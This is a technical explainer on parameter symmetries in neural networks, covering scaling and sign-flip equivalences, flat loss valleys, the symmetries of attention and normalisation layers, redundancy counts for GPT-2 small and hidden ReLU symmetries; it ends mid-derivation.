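# Equivalent weights in neural networks: scaling symmetries, flat valleys and what they mean for training and interpretation

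## Why different weights can compute the same function

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the form of the function, called the architecture, and a training program then adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. In nearly every architecture in use, many different settings of the weights give exactly the same function. Some of these settings are isolated from one another, while others form continuous curves or surfaces along which the function stays the same. A parameter symmetry is an invertible change of the weights that leaves the function unchanged for every input.

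These symmetries account for much of how the error varies with the weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review of the field, attributes to them large families of equivalent solutions and many directions in which the weights can change while the error hardly does. The weights of a trained network are therefore one of many equivalent solutions, and some of what they seem to show depends on which solution the training happened to reach.

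### Layers, loss and curvature

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum, the activation. Two common activations are ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer of h neurons and a single output, the network computes

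f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x) + … + v_hσ(w_h·x),

where wᵢ is the list of weights going into neuron i, vᵢ is the weight on its output and σ is the activation. (Real networks also have biases, constants that each neuron adds to its sum. They complicate the formulas without changing the argument here.)

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. It depends on the weights, so one can picture it as a height over weight space, which has one axis per weight. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives and points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly stepping in the opposite direction. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along its eigenvectors. At a minimum, an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 is a flat direction, meaning the loss does not change along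 it to second order.

### A model with two weights

The smallest model that shows all this has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = abx. Let the target be f(x) = x, and let the inputs have a mean square of 1. Half the mean squared error is then

L = ½(ab − 1)².

The loss is zero at every point on the hyperbola ab = 1, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). These solutions all produce the same output for any input x, since abx = x.

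The gradient is (ab − 1)(b, a). The Hessian has rows (b², 2ab − 1) and (2ab − 1, a²), which become (b², 1) and (1, a²) on the hyperbola ab = 1. There, it sends the vector (a, −b) to zero, because the entries of the product are b(ab − 1) and a(1 − ab). It multiplies the vector (b, a) by a² + b². So each minimum has one flat direction, along the hyperbola, and one curved direction, perpendicular to it.

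The loss is constant along the hyperbola, but its curvature across the hyperbola varies. The curvature is 1 + 1 = 2 at (1, 1) and 100 + 0.01 = 100.01 at (10, 0.1), about fifty times as much, although the network computes the same function at both points. A step of length 0.1 across the hyperbola raises the loss to about 0.01 at (1, 1) and to about 0.5 at (10, 0.1).

Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, use pairs of such weights as their minimal model and warn that the zero eigenvalue holds only at the minima. On the hyperbola ab = 2, for example, the loss is ½ at every point, but at (√2, √2) the Hessian has eigenvalues 5 and −1, and the −1 belongs to the direction tangent to the curve. Because the curve bends away from its tangent, a step of length t along the tangent changes the product from 2 to 2 − t²/2, which is closer to the target. A symmetry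 keeps the loss constant along a curve, but this implies zero curvature along the tangent only where the gradient is zero.

The Fisher matrix avoids this complication. It measures how much small changes in the weights alter the model's outputs. For the two-weight model with Gaussian noise of unit variance, it has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and it is zero along (a, −b) at every point, not only at minima. Where ab = 1, it equals the Hessian.

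### Orbits, fibres and the quotient space

Multiplying a by any nonzero number c and b by 1/c leaves the product ab unchanged. This is a rescaling symmetry. Applying two rescalings in a row gives another rescaling, and another rescaling can undo each one, so they form a mathematical group. The orbit of a point is the set of all settings that a group of symmetries can reach from it. The orbit of (1, 1) is both branches of the hyperbola ab = 1.

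The fibre of a function is the set of all weight settings that compute it, whether or not a symmetry connects them. For the function f(x) = x, the fibre and the orbit are the same hyperbola. For f(x) = 0, the fibre is the set ab = 0, which consists of the two coordinate axes. This fibre is made up of three separate orbits, since no rescaling takes (1, 0) to (0, 1), or either of them to (0, 0). *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey of the subject, calls a group of symmetries complete when every fibre is a single orbit. The weights are then identifiable up to that group. The rescalings of the two-weight model fail this condition only on the axes.

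Treating all the points of an orbit as a single point gives the quotient space. In the two-weight model, away from the axes, this space has one coordinate, the product p = ab. The loss in that coordinate is ½(p − 1)², which has one minimum, with curvature 1. The earlier curvatures of 2 and 100.01 therefore differed only because of the choice of weights, not because of the function. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, construct the same kind of space for networks with one hidden layer. They conclude that one should measure curvature and complexity on the quotient, because the raw values partly reflect the representation. However, the quotient is a smooth space only where the flat directions of the function are exactly the directions along the orbit, and this condition fails on the axes of the two-weight model.

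### Continuous symmetries make valleys, discrete ones make copies

As c grows smoothly from 1 to 10, the weights move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) and stay at the minimum throughout. A connected, continuous set of weights with the same minimal loss is called a valley. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) prove more generally, in *Symmetries, Flat Minima, and the Conserved Quantities of Gradient Flow*, that every point on the orbit of a minimum is also a minimum, so a continuous group of symmetries usually stretches a minimum into a valley.

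Setting c = −1 instead takes (1, 1) to (−1, −1), on the other branch of the hyperbola. Any path between the branches must cross a point where a = 0 or b = 0, and the loss there is ½, so a barrier separates the two equally good branches. A sign flip is a discrete symmetry, which means it cannot be applied partially.

Swapping neurons is the most familiar discrete symmetry. The next layer adds up the contributions of a hidden layer's neurons, and the order of a sum does not matter, so exchanging two neurons in that hidden layer, together with all their weights, changes the network's position in weight space but not its function. Zhao, Walters and colleagues point out that the group of such swaps is finite, so it produces no flat directions.

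A network's symmetries depend on its activation function. ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z) for positive c, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d₁ independent scaling factors and d₁! orderings for a layer of d₁ such neurons. Ten neurons therefore have a ten-dimensional family of equivalent weights for each of 3,628,800 orderings. Rescaling fails for tanh, since 2·tanh(0.5) is 0.92 and tanh(1) is 0.76. In place of rescaling, each tanh neuron has a sign flip, v·tanh(w·x) = (−v)·tanh(−w·x). Ten tanh neurons therefore have 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings, and in general each is an isolated point of the fibre.

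The copies are separate only when the network has no spare neurons. If the two-weight model gains a second pair, so that f(x) = (ab + a′b′)x, the first pair can move from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) with the loss at zero throughout. The second pair starts at (0, 0). Raising b′ to 1 changes nothing because a′ is 0. Lowering b to 0 while raising a′ to 1 at the same rate keeps the sum at 1. The first pair now contributes nothing, so a can move from 1 to −1 without changing the function. Lowering b to −1 while returning a′ to 0 at the same rate again keeps the sum at 1, and b′ can then return to 0. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek et al., 2021) proves a similar result for neuron swaps. Once a network is wider than its target function requires, the equivalent minima that extra neurons generate join into one connected set. The contrast between valleys and copies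 is therefore much less sharp in the oversized networks that people train in practice than in a network of minimal width.

### Three sources of degeneracy

A minimum is degenerate if it has flat directions, and the architecture's symmetry is only one possible cause. Distinguishing the causes is useful because they differ in how moving the weights affects the function.

The architecture can make different weights equivalent. In the formula abx, multiplying a by a nonzero number and dividing b by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged for every input, including untested ones, whatever the target. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) makes the same point about ReLU networks, and adds that this redundancy doesn't change which functions a network can express but can still affect training.

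Valleys can also form because there is too little data or because the task leaves something open. The model f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has no parameter symmetry, since different weights always give different functions. If its only training example is the input (1, 1) with target 2, every setting with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly, and these settings form a valley. They still compute different functions. On the input (1, 0), the weights (1, 1) return 1 and the weights (3, −1) return 3. Adding a training example with the input (1, 0) would determine both weights.

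Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, calculates the size of this freedom for networks with a smooth activation and more weights (n) than training examples (d). The weight settings with zero loss, if there are any, generically form a surface of dimension n − d. On that surface, the Hessian has n − d zero eigenvalues and d positive ones. For the two-weight model trained on one example, the dimension is 2 − 1 = 1, and the single flat direction is the rescaling. Cooper's count already includes the flat directions that come from the architecture, so adding them would count them twice.

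A task can leave the same kind of freedom even with unlimited data. Ersoy and colleagues take f(x₁, x₂) = a₁b₁x₁ + a₂b₂x₂ and at first set a target only for the product a₁b₁. If no weight is zero, three of the four directions in weight space are then flat. Two are rescalings, one within each pair, and the third changes a₂b₂ and therefore the function. Adding a target for a₂b₂ makes that third direction curved and leaves the two rescalings flat. Ersoy and colleagues call symmetries that a further requirement can break in this way "contingent".

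Different weights can also compute the same function when a neuron is dead or duplicated. *Singularities Affect Dynamics of Learning in Neuromanifolds* (Amari, Park and Ozeki, 2006) starts from a single neuron, v·tanh(w·x). Normally, the only way to change its weights without changing its output is to flip the signs of both v and w. If v = 0, the neuron is dead: its output is zero for every w, so its incoming weights can take any value. If two neurons share the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so 3·tanh(x) can be written as tanh(x) + 2·tanh(x) or 5·tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x). These weight changes preserve the output for all inputs, as a symmetry of the architecture does, but they are possible only at special points of weight space. Dong and Cheng have to exclude such points before their quotient becomes a smooth space.

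In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible networks, which have more neurons than their function needs, matter even though a random choice of weights has probability zero of producing one. Training does not choose weights at random, and it may well favour solutions that need fewer neurons than the network has. Amari and colleagues add that a network passing near such a solution during training can slow down there for a long time, even when its eventual solution lies elsewhere.

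The architecture of a tanh network gives it only discrete symmetries, so if training ends in a valley, the valley must come from the data, the task or a redundant neuron.

### Where the subject came from

Farrugia-Roberts credits Robert Hecht-Nielsen with starting the search for such symmetries in 1990, when he observed that swapping hidden neurons doesn't change a network's function. Hecht-Nielsen also asked whether the obvious symmetries account for all the cases in which two networks compute the same function. In *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*, Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) worked out the group formed by swaps and sign flips in tanh networks.

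In 1992, Héctor Sussmann proved that two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons compute the same function only if they differ by neuron swaps and sign flips. Fefferman and Markel extended this to any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), under generic conditions that include having no zero weights. Under these conditions, a network's outputs determine its number of layers, its number of neurons and, up to swaps and flips, every weight. This requires the outputs for all possible inputs, which no training set provides.

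Other researchers studied the cases that these theorems exclude. Shun-ichi Amari and colleagues examined what happens where the Fisher matrix loses rank. Classical statistics uses the inverse of that matrix to measure how accurate an estimate is, but the inverse does not exist at a dead or duplicated neuron. Standard criteria for choosing the size of a model also fail there. Sumio Watanabe used algebraic geometry to replace the missing theory. His *Algebraic Information Geometry for Learning Machines with Singularities* (2000) treats layered networks as singular models, for which the usual bell-curve approximations do not hold however much data one has. Changing the target of the two-weight model to zero shows the difficulty. The loss becomes ½a²b², and its minima are the two axes. The Hessian is zero where the axes cross, so no quadratic bowl approximates the loss there.

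### What this means in practice

Equivalent weights compute the same outputs but behave differently under training. Near a minimum, gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. This limit is 1 at (1, 1) and about 0.02 at (10, 0.1). The point of the valley that training approaches therefore matters, and it depends partly on the starting weights. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) shows for this model that, in the idealised case of infinitely small steps, the imbalance a² − b² never changes, and for positive starting weights it determines the endpoint. Real training takes finite steps, often with noise and extra penalties on the weights, and how closely it follows this rule is a separate question.

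Equivalent weights also make it harder to judge whether training has finished. The settings (1.049, 1.049) and (10, 0.11) both have a product of 1.1 and a loss of 0.005, but the length of the gradient is 0.15 at the first and 1.0 at the second. A stopping rule based on gradient length could therefore end training at the first setting and continue it at the second, even though both compute the same function. The weights can also keep moving along a valley after the function has stopped changing.

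Equivalent weights also complicate reading and comparing networks. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, though they are about 9 units apart. Their average, (5.5, 0.55), has a product of 3.03 and a loss of about 2.05, far worse than either. An observer who saw b = 0.1 in one network and b = 1 in another might conclude that the second weight matters less in the first network, but the networks differ only in how a product of 1 is split between the two weights.

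## Listing the symmetries of an architecture

In the two-weight model, multiplying a by a nonzero constant and dividing b by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, because the model simply multiplies the two weights together. A large network has many places where one weight matrix is applied to the output of another, sometimes with an operation in between. Checking these places one at a time reveals most of the network's symmetries.

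Suppose a block computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ produces a vector z of h numbers, σ acts on z and W₂ reads the result. Multiplying W₁ by an invertible h × h matrix g changes z to gz. The second matrix can compensate if σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z) for every z, where ρ(g) is again an invertible matrix. The pair W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ and gW₁ then computes the same function as W₂ and W₁. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues derive much of their catalogue of symmetries from this one fact. As a procedure it has four steps:

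1. Find a place where two weight matrices meet, and write down the operation between them.
2. Work out which invertible matrices g pass through the operation in this sense.
3. Write down the group they form and its action on every weight involved. A bias that the first layer adds to z changes along with W₁, from b to gb.
4. Apply a randomly chosen member of the group to the real network and compare the outputs before and after.

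A symmetry of one block is also a symmetry of the whole network, as long as the block's weights affect the rest of the network only through the function the block computes. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* proves this for stacked layers, sums, products and several other ways of combining parts. The rule can fail when a network uses the same matrix in two places.

The numerical check in step 4 needs a tolerance because computers round, although doubling one matrix and halving its partner causes no rounding, since both factors are powers of two. The check also needs a control, which is a transformation known to be invalid. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-2 language models, released in 2019, with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. Valid transformations preserved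 the outputs to machine precision, and deliberately invalid ones caused large errors. The test catches mistakes such as a forgotten bias, but it can't find symmetries that nobody has thought to try.

### What common layers allow

When there is no operation between two weight matrices, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves their product unchanged for every invertible h × h matrix g, because W₂g⁻¹gW₁ = W₂W₁. The group of these matrices has h² dimensions, and the two-weight model is the case h = 1. All h² directions change the weights as long as at least one of the two weight matrices has rank h.

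Low-rank adapters have this form. To fine-tune a large model with fewer resources, engineers freeze a weight matrix W and train only a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The network's output depends on B and A only through their product, so an adapter of rank 8 has 64 redundant directions. Training usually starts with B = 0, where the fibre is larger than the orbit because any A gives the same function, just as any a does in the two-weight model when b is 0.

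An activation that acts on each neuron separately blocks most of these transformations. ReLU turns the vector (0, −1) into (0, 0). Rotating the vector by 90 degrees first gives (1, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and no later matrix can turn (0, 0) into (1, 0). Rotations therefore fail, and only positive scalings of single neurons and swaps of neurons remain. Scaling also works for a power activation such as z², but multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c then requires dividing its outgoing weights by c². Tanh allows sign flips and swaps.

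GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that GPT-2 uses, allows neurons to be swapped but doesn't allow scaling or sign flips. Doubling its input from 1 to 2 raises its output from 0.84 to 1.95, while scaling would require 1.68. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) therefore leaves GELU layers out of its method for rebalancing paired matrices.

Many recent language models use a gated layer instead, SwiGLU, which computes

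W_down[Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)],

where Swish is another smooth activation and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For a fixed gate the output is linear in W_up x. One can therefore multiply row j of W_up by c and divide column j of W_down by c, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) sets out neuron by neuron. Negative values of c work too. The gate matrix has to stay as it is, because Swish does not scale, and the entry-by-entry product rules out mixing one neuron with another.

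Normalisation layers produce two different symmetries. Batch normalisation subtracts from each neuron's weighted input its mean over a batch of examples, then divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive factor c multiplies both the centred input and the standard deviation by c, so c cancels (apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator). No other weights have to change to compensate, although the size of the weights still affects training. Layer normalisation standardises the vector of activations for a single example, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, pairs each gain with the next layer's weights on that coordinate. Multiplying the gain by c and dividing those weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. If the layer also adds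 a learned shift, the shift must be multiplied by c as well.

The softmax function turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the common factor cancels in the division. Adding one vector u to every row of the final weight matrix has this effect, since it changes every score by u·x, where x is the input to that layer. This is a symmetry of the network's function if we take its output to be the probabilities, but not if we take it to be the scores.

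### Attention

A transformer, the architecture of most current language models, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector of d numbers. Its attention heads move information between tokens. Each head has four matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, for queries, keys, values and output, and an inner width k that is usually much smaller than d. Writing tokens as row vectors, the head computes a score for each pair of tokens m and n,

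s(m, n) = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ/√k,

and softmax turns the scores for token m into positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for token m is the average of the vectors x_n W_V under those weights, multiplied by W_O.

The query and key matrices enter only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, and the value and output matrices only through W_V W_O. For any invertible k × k matrices M and N, the replacements

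W_Q → W_Q M, W_K → W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ, W_V → W_V N, W_O → N⁻¹W_O

leave the head's function unchanged. Each head thus has k² directions for its query–key pair and another k² for its value–output pair. If k and d are both 1, each pair is a copy of the two-weight model. Since the layer adds up its heads, it also allows one to swap them.

In GPT-2 the queries, keys and values have biases, which transform along with their matrices and add further redundancy. A key bias adds the same amount to all of token m's scores, which doesn't change the softmax output, so the key bias has no effect. Because the averaging weights sum to 1, a value bias adds the same vector to every token's output, and the output bias can add that vector instead.

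Many models represent word order with rotary position embeddings, which divide the k coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score now contains W_Q R W_Kᵀ, where R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A matrix M is a symmetry only if MRM⁻¹ = R for every distance. Doubling one coordinate of a pair fails this test. For example, if R is a quarter turn, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and M has diagonal entries 2 and 1, then MRM⁻¹ has rows (0, −2) and (0.5, 0).

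Within each pair of coordinates, M can rotate and scale both coordinates together, which gives a 2 × 2 block with rows (a, −b) and (b, a). Each of the k/2 pairs has two free numbers, so M has k free directions instead of k². For a head of width 64, the query–key pair has 64 free directions instead of 4,096. Wang and Wang's *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026) gives the same reduction. The value–output pair keeps all k² directions because the rotation is not applied to it. *GaugeQuant* (2026) describes a method that rotates weights to make them easier to store at low precision. It considers only rotations without scaling, which gives 32 angles for a query–key pair of width 64. The method does not rotate that pair because so few angles would hardly help.

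Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that the older method of adding a position vector to each token does not shrink the symmetry group as rotary embeddings do, since it changes only the input to attention. They also suggest that rotary embeddings have become popular partly because the smaller symmetry group lets the same number of weights express more functions. Their argument does not show that the additional functions are useful.

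Grouped-query attention saves memory by having several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. The query heads in a group must then use the same M, and their output matrices must use the same N. In a layer with 32 query heads of width 128 in 8 groups, the value–output pairs have 8 × 128² = 131,072 symmetry directions, a quarter of the 524,288 they would have without grouping. With rotary embeddings, the query–key pairs add only 8 × 128 = 1,024.

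| Where weights meet | What lies between | Transformations that leave the function unchanged | Continuous directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers, inner width h | Nothing | Any invertible h × h matrix | h² |
| Low-rank adapter BA, rank r | Nothing | Any invertible r × r matrix | r² |
| ReLU layer, h neurons | ReLU | Positive scaling of each neuron; swaps | h |
| Tanh layer | Tanh | Sign flips; swaps | 0 |
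| GELU layer | GELU | Swaps | 0 |
| SwiGLU layer, h neurons | Product with the gate | Scaling of each up–down pair; swaps that include the gate | h |
| Batch normalisation, h neurons | Division by the standard deviation | Positive scaling of each neuron's incoming weights | h |
| Layer-normalisation gains, width d | Nothing | Scaling of each gain against the weights that read it | d |
| Softmax output, d inputs | Softmax | Adding one vector to every row of the matrix | d |
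| Query–key pair, width k | Dot product | Any invertible k × k matrix | k² |
| Query–key pair with rotary embeddings | Rotation by position | Rotation and scaling of each coordinate pair | k |
| Value–output pair, width k | Weighted average over tokens | Any invertible k × k matrix | k² |

### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, each of width 64, and no rotary embeddings. Each head has 64² = 4,096 symmetry directions for its query–key pair and another 4,096 for its value–output pair. The total is 98,304 per layer and 1,179,648 for the model, just under 1% of its 124 million weights. With rotary embeddings, the same model would have 599,040 directions.

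The rest of the table adds few continuous directions. Each layer contains two layer normalisations of width 768, whose gains add 18,432 directions across the model, and the key and value biases add another 18,432. GPT-2's other hidden layers use GELU, so they add swaps but no continuous directions.

The softmax shift adds the same vector u to every row of the output matrix. GPT-2 also uses this matrix to embed its input tokens, so the shift adds u to every input vector too. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each input, and subtracting u from all the position vectors cancels the change. The shift is therefore still a symmetry, with 768 directions.

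A much larger family of symmetries involves all the layers at once. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so every layer reads from and writes to one running vector per token, called the residual stream. *ARO* (2026), a study of optimisers for large models, describes how to rotate this vector without changing the model's output, by adjusting the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix to compensate for the same rotation. Tran and colleagues point out that this strictly works only with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, so it allows only rotations that leave the vector of all ones unchanged.

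van Nierop (2024), in *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, counts these restricted rotations for GPT-2 small. They form a family of dimension 767 × 766/2 = 293,761 and bring the total to 1,473,409. However, this count allows the input and output embeddings to change independently, and in GPT-2 they are the same matrix, with a learned gain for each coordinate just before its second use. Elsewhere in the network the following matrix can absorb the gains. At the output it cannot, because its role as the input embedding already determines how it must rotate. Unless some of the final gains happen to be equal, no continuous rotation meets both demands. The 293,761 directions therefore belong to a version of GPT-2 with separate input and output matrices, and the figure of 1.18 million is the safer one for the model that OpenAI released.

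### When the list is complete

Nothing in the procedure guarantees that the resulting group is complete, so that every fibre is a single orbit. That takes a separate proof.

Sussmann's theorem gives a complete list of the symmetries for tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons. A network meets this last condition if every neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two neurons have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists similar theorems for several other kinds of network. For example, swapping neurons is the only symmetry of networks built from Gaussian bumps.

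*Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (Tran, Vo et al., 2025) gives the corresponding result for attention. It covers layers of heads without biases in which the head width is at most d, the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O have the maximum rank that the head width allows, and no two heads have the same query–key product. Two such layers with the same number of heads compute the same function for inputs of every length only if reordering the heads and applying the invertible matrices M and N for each head turns one layer into the other.

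The proof uses the fact that if a sum of heads with different query–key products is zero for every input, then each head's value–output product must be zero. Subtracting one of the two equivalent layers from the other gives a sum that is zero for every input. Any head whose query–key product has no match in the other layer would then need a value–output product of zero, which the rank condition rules out. The heads therefore pair up with equal query–key products, and subtracting again shows that their value–output products are equal too. Finally, any two ways of writing a matrix of rank k as a product with inner width k differ only by an invertible k × k matrix.

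When the conditions fail, the weights can change in more ways without changing the network's function, much as they can with redundant neurons. If two heads have the same query–key product, only the sum of their value–output products affects the output. If a head's value–output product is zero, its queries and keys can be anything. These cases have probability zero under random initialization, but training may move a network close to them.

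Wang and Wang find the same group for standard attention under related conditions. They assume that the matrices have full column rank and that the inputs can steer each head's attention separately, a condition they call head-wise controllability. For rotary embeddings, they find the smaller group of 2 × 2 blocks, as do Tran and colleagues. Wang and Wang count over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million weights, which is consistent with the count above.

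Listing the symmetries of a whole model is harder than listing those of a single layer. Wang and Wang give a model's symmetry group as the product of the groups of its layers. That product cannot include a rotation of the residual stream, which changes every layer at once and alters what each layer computes on its own. In their 2025 paper, Tran and colleagues leave the full symmetry group of a transformer block as an open question, and mention scalings from ReLU and layer normalisation that their group omits. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* gives a condition for a list assembled layer by layer to be complete, at least for continuous symmetries: the function of the whole network must determine the function of each part. A product of matrices violates this condition, since W₂W₁ does not determine W₁. Transformers with a residual stream that can be rotated violate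 it for the same reason.

The same study does find all the local symmetries of grouped-query attention for heads without rotary embeddings. Near any point where the matrices have full rank and the query–key products all differ, every equivalent setting of the weights comes from choosing one M and one N per group.

### Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks

The exceptions to the theorems have zero volume in weight space for tanh networks and attention, but they can fill a region for ReLU networks. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses "hidden symmetry" for any equivalence that swaps and positive scalings do not explain.

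A network with a single input x shows how one arises. Let the first layer compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let a neuron in the second layer compute

ReLU(ReLU(−x) + w·ReLU(x) − 1).

The network ReLU(w·ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 1) computes the same function, ReLU(−x − 1), for every w ≤ 0. If x is negative, w multiplies zero. If x is positive and w ≤ 0, the output neuron's total is at most −1, so its output is zero. The valley in w ends at zero, since w = 0.5 gives an output of 1.5 at x = 5 instead of 0. No group of scalings produces a valley with an edge like this.

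Here, the two neurons that w connects are never active for the same input. Grigsby and colleagues describe three further mechanisms. First, a neuron may be inactive for every input and remain so under small changes to its weights. This happens easily beyond the first hidden layer, where neurons receive only non-negative inputs, so negative weights and a negative bias keep a neuron off. Second, a later ReLU may map different outputs of earlier layers to the same value, which erases the effect of the earlier weights. Third, a layer's outputs may fill only part of the space available to them. If the second output is always twice the first, a neuron that receives both with weights w₁ and w₂ depends only on w₁ + 2w₂.

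Several results give conditions under which a network has no hidden symmetries. Each ReLU neuron switches on or off along a boundary in the input space, and a deeper neuron's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier neuron's. Rolnick and Kording showed in 2020 that one can reconstruct the weights from these bends, up to swaps and scalings, if two conditions hold. The boundaries of every two neurons in adjacent layers must cross, and the network must compute different linear functions on neighbouring regions with different patterns of active neurons. In the example above, the second-layer neuron's boundary is x = −1 and that of ReLU(x) is x = 0, so they do not cross.

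In the same year, Phuong and Lampert proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, there is a set of weights with positive volume that has no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same when every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input. Neither theorem shows that such weights are typical. Earlier work by Grigsby and others had shown that weights with hidden symmetries also occupy positive volume in every ReLU architecture with at least one hidden layer.

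To find out which kind is more common, Grigsby and colleagues estimated how many independent changes of function the weights of randomly initialised networks can produce. Their results suggest that the probability of having no hidden symmetry falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards 1 as the width and the input dimension grow together. Although these networks were untrained, a count of scalings alone is best treated as a lower bound on the symmetries of a deep ReLU network.

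Equivalent ReLU networks can even differ in depth. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both sides equal 0 when x is negative, x when x is between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is greater than 1. The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one, so no change confined to two adjacent layers can turn one into the other.

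Zhang and Bölcskei give a complete set of moves for such cases by translating networks into Łukasiewicz logic, where truth values can be anywhere between 0 and 1. In this logic, "not x" is 1 − x, and one form of "x or y" is the smaller of 1 and x + y. ReLU networks with whole-number weights and outputs between 0 and 1 correspond to formulas in this logic. Chang proved that if two formulas always have the same truth value, a finite series of steps using the logic's axioms turns one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei apply this result to networks and extend it to rational and real weights with additional axioms. Their result holds for inputs between 0 and 1 and excludes certain degenerate networks.

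This kind of completeness differs from Sussmann's. The axioms connect any two equivalent networks, whatever their shapes, but the intermediate formulas need not correspond to networks. The axioms also don't directly give the number of flat directions at a particular setting of the weights, which is what matters for training.

### Searching for symmetries by training

Finding a new architecture's symmetries by hand is slow and can miss some. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) automate the search in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. At every point in weight space, they look for a direction along which the output does not change to first order. In the two-weight model, this direction is (a, −b). Following it from (1, 1) gives the points (eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ), which are the same points that the rescaling symmetry produces.

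For larger networks, they train a second neural network to propose the moves. It takes the current weights and an element of a group, and returns new weights. The training objective penalises any change in the original network's output, and any difference between the result of two successive moves and that of the single move that should combine them. Another term prevents the trivial solution of leaving the weights unchanged, and a last one discourages learning the same move twice.

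On small linear and ReLU networks, the learned moves followed the known symmetries. A separate solver, limited to simpler kinds of movement, recovered symmetry groups of up to eight dimensions without being given the number of dimensions in advance. In a ReLU network with 88 weights, the method worked better on part of the network than on the whole. One search covered only the 10 weights attached to one hidden neuron and had to preserve that part's own output. Its moves changed the full network's output 5.8 times less than moves of similar size found by searching over all the weights.

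Most of the new symmetries from this search hold only for a chosen set of inputs. They change the incoming weights of one neuron and adjust the outgoing weights of others to compensate. For example, take f(x) = u₁tanh(v₁x) + u₂tanh(v₂x) with all four weights equal to 1. Raising v₁ to 2 and lowering u₂ to 0.734 keeps the output at x = 1 at 1.523, but changes the output at x = 0.5 from 0.924 to 1.101. Keeping the output fixed at k inputs requires k neurons to compensate. These symmetries exist because the data don't fully constrain the weights, so further training examples can remove them.

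Zhao and colleagues applied the same idea to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They edited one feedforward block and tried to preserve the model's outputs on one 16-token passage. The edit changed the selected weights by 0.069%, and those outputs changed about 129 times less than under a random edit of similar size. Without the compensating neurons, the outputs changed 49 times more than with them. The outputs are preserved only approximately, and the paper's error bounds grow with the length of the move, so a learned symmetry is more reliable for small steps along a valley than for large ones.

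## Counting the flat directions of a trained network

An architecture's known symmetries set a lower limit on the number of directions in which a network's weights can move without changing its function. Dead neurons, hidden symmetries and gaps in the data can add more, so the number at a particular setting of the weights has to be measured, using the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs and loss.

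### Why a symmetry gives a zero eigenvalue

A continuous symmetry moves the weights θ along a curve. Let v(θ) be the velocity at which the curve leaves θ. For the rescaling that multiplies a by eᵗ and b by e⁻ᵗ, v is (a, −b). The loss is constant along the curve, so its slope in the direction v is zero:

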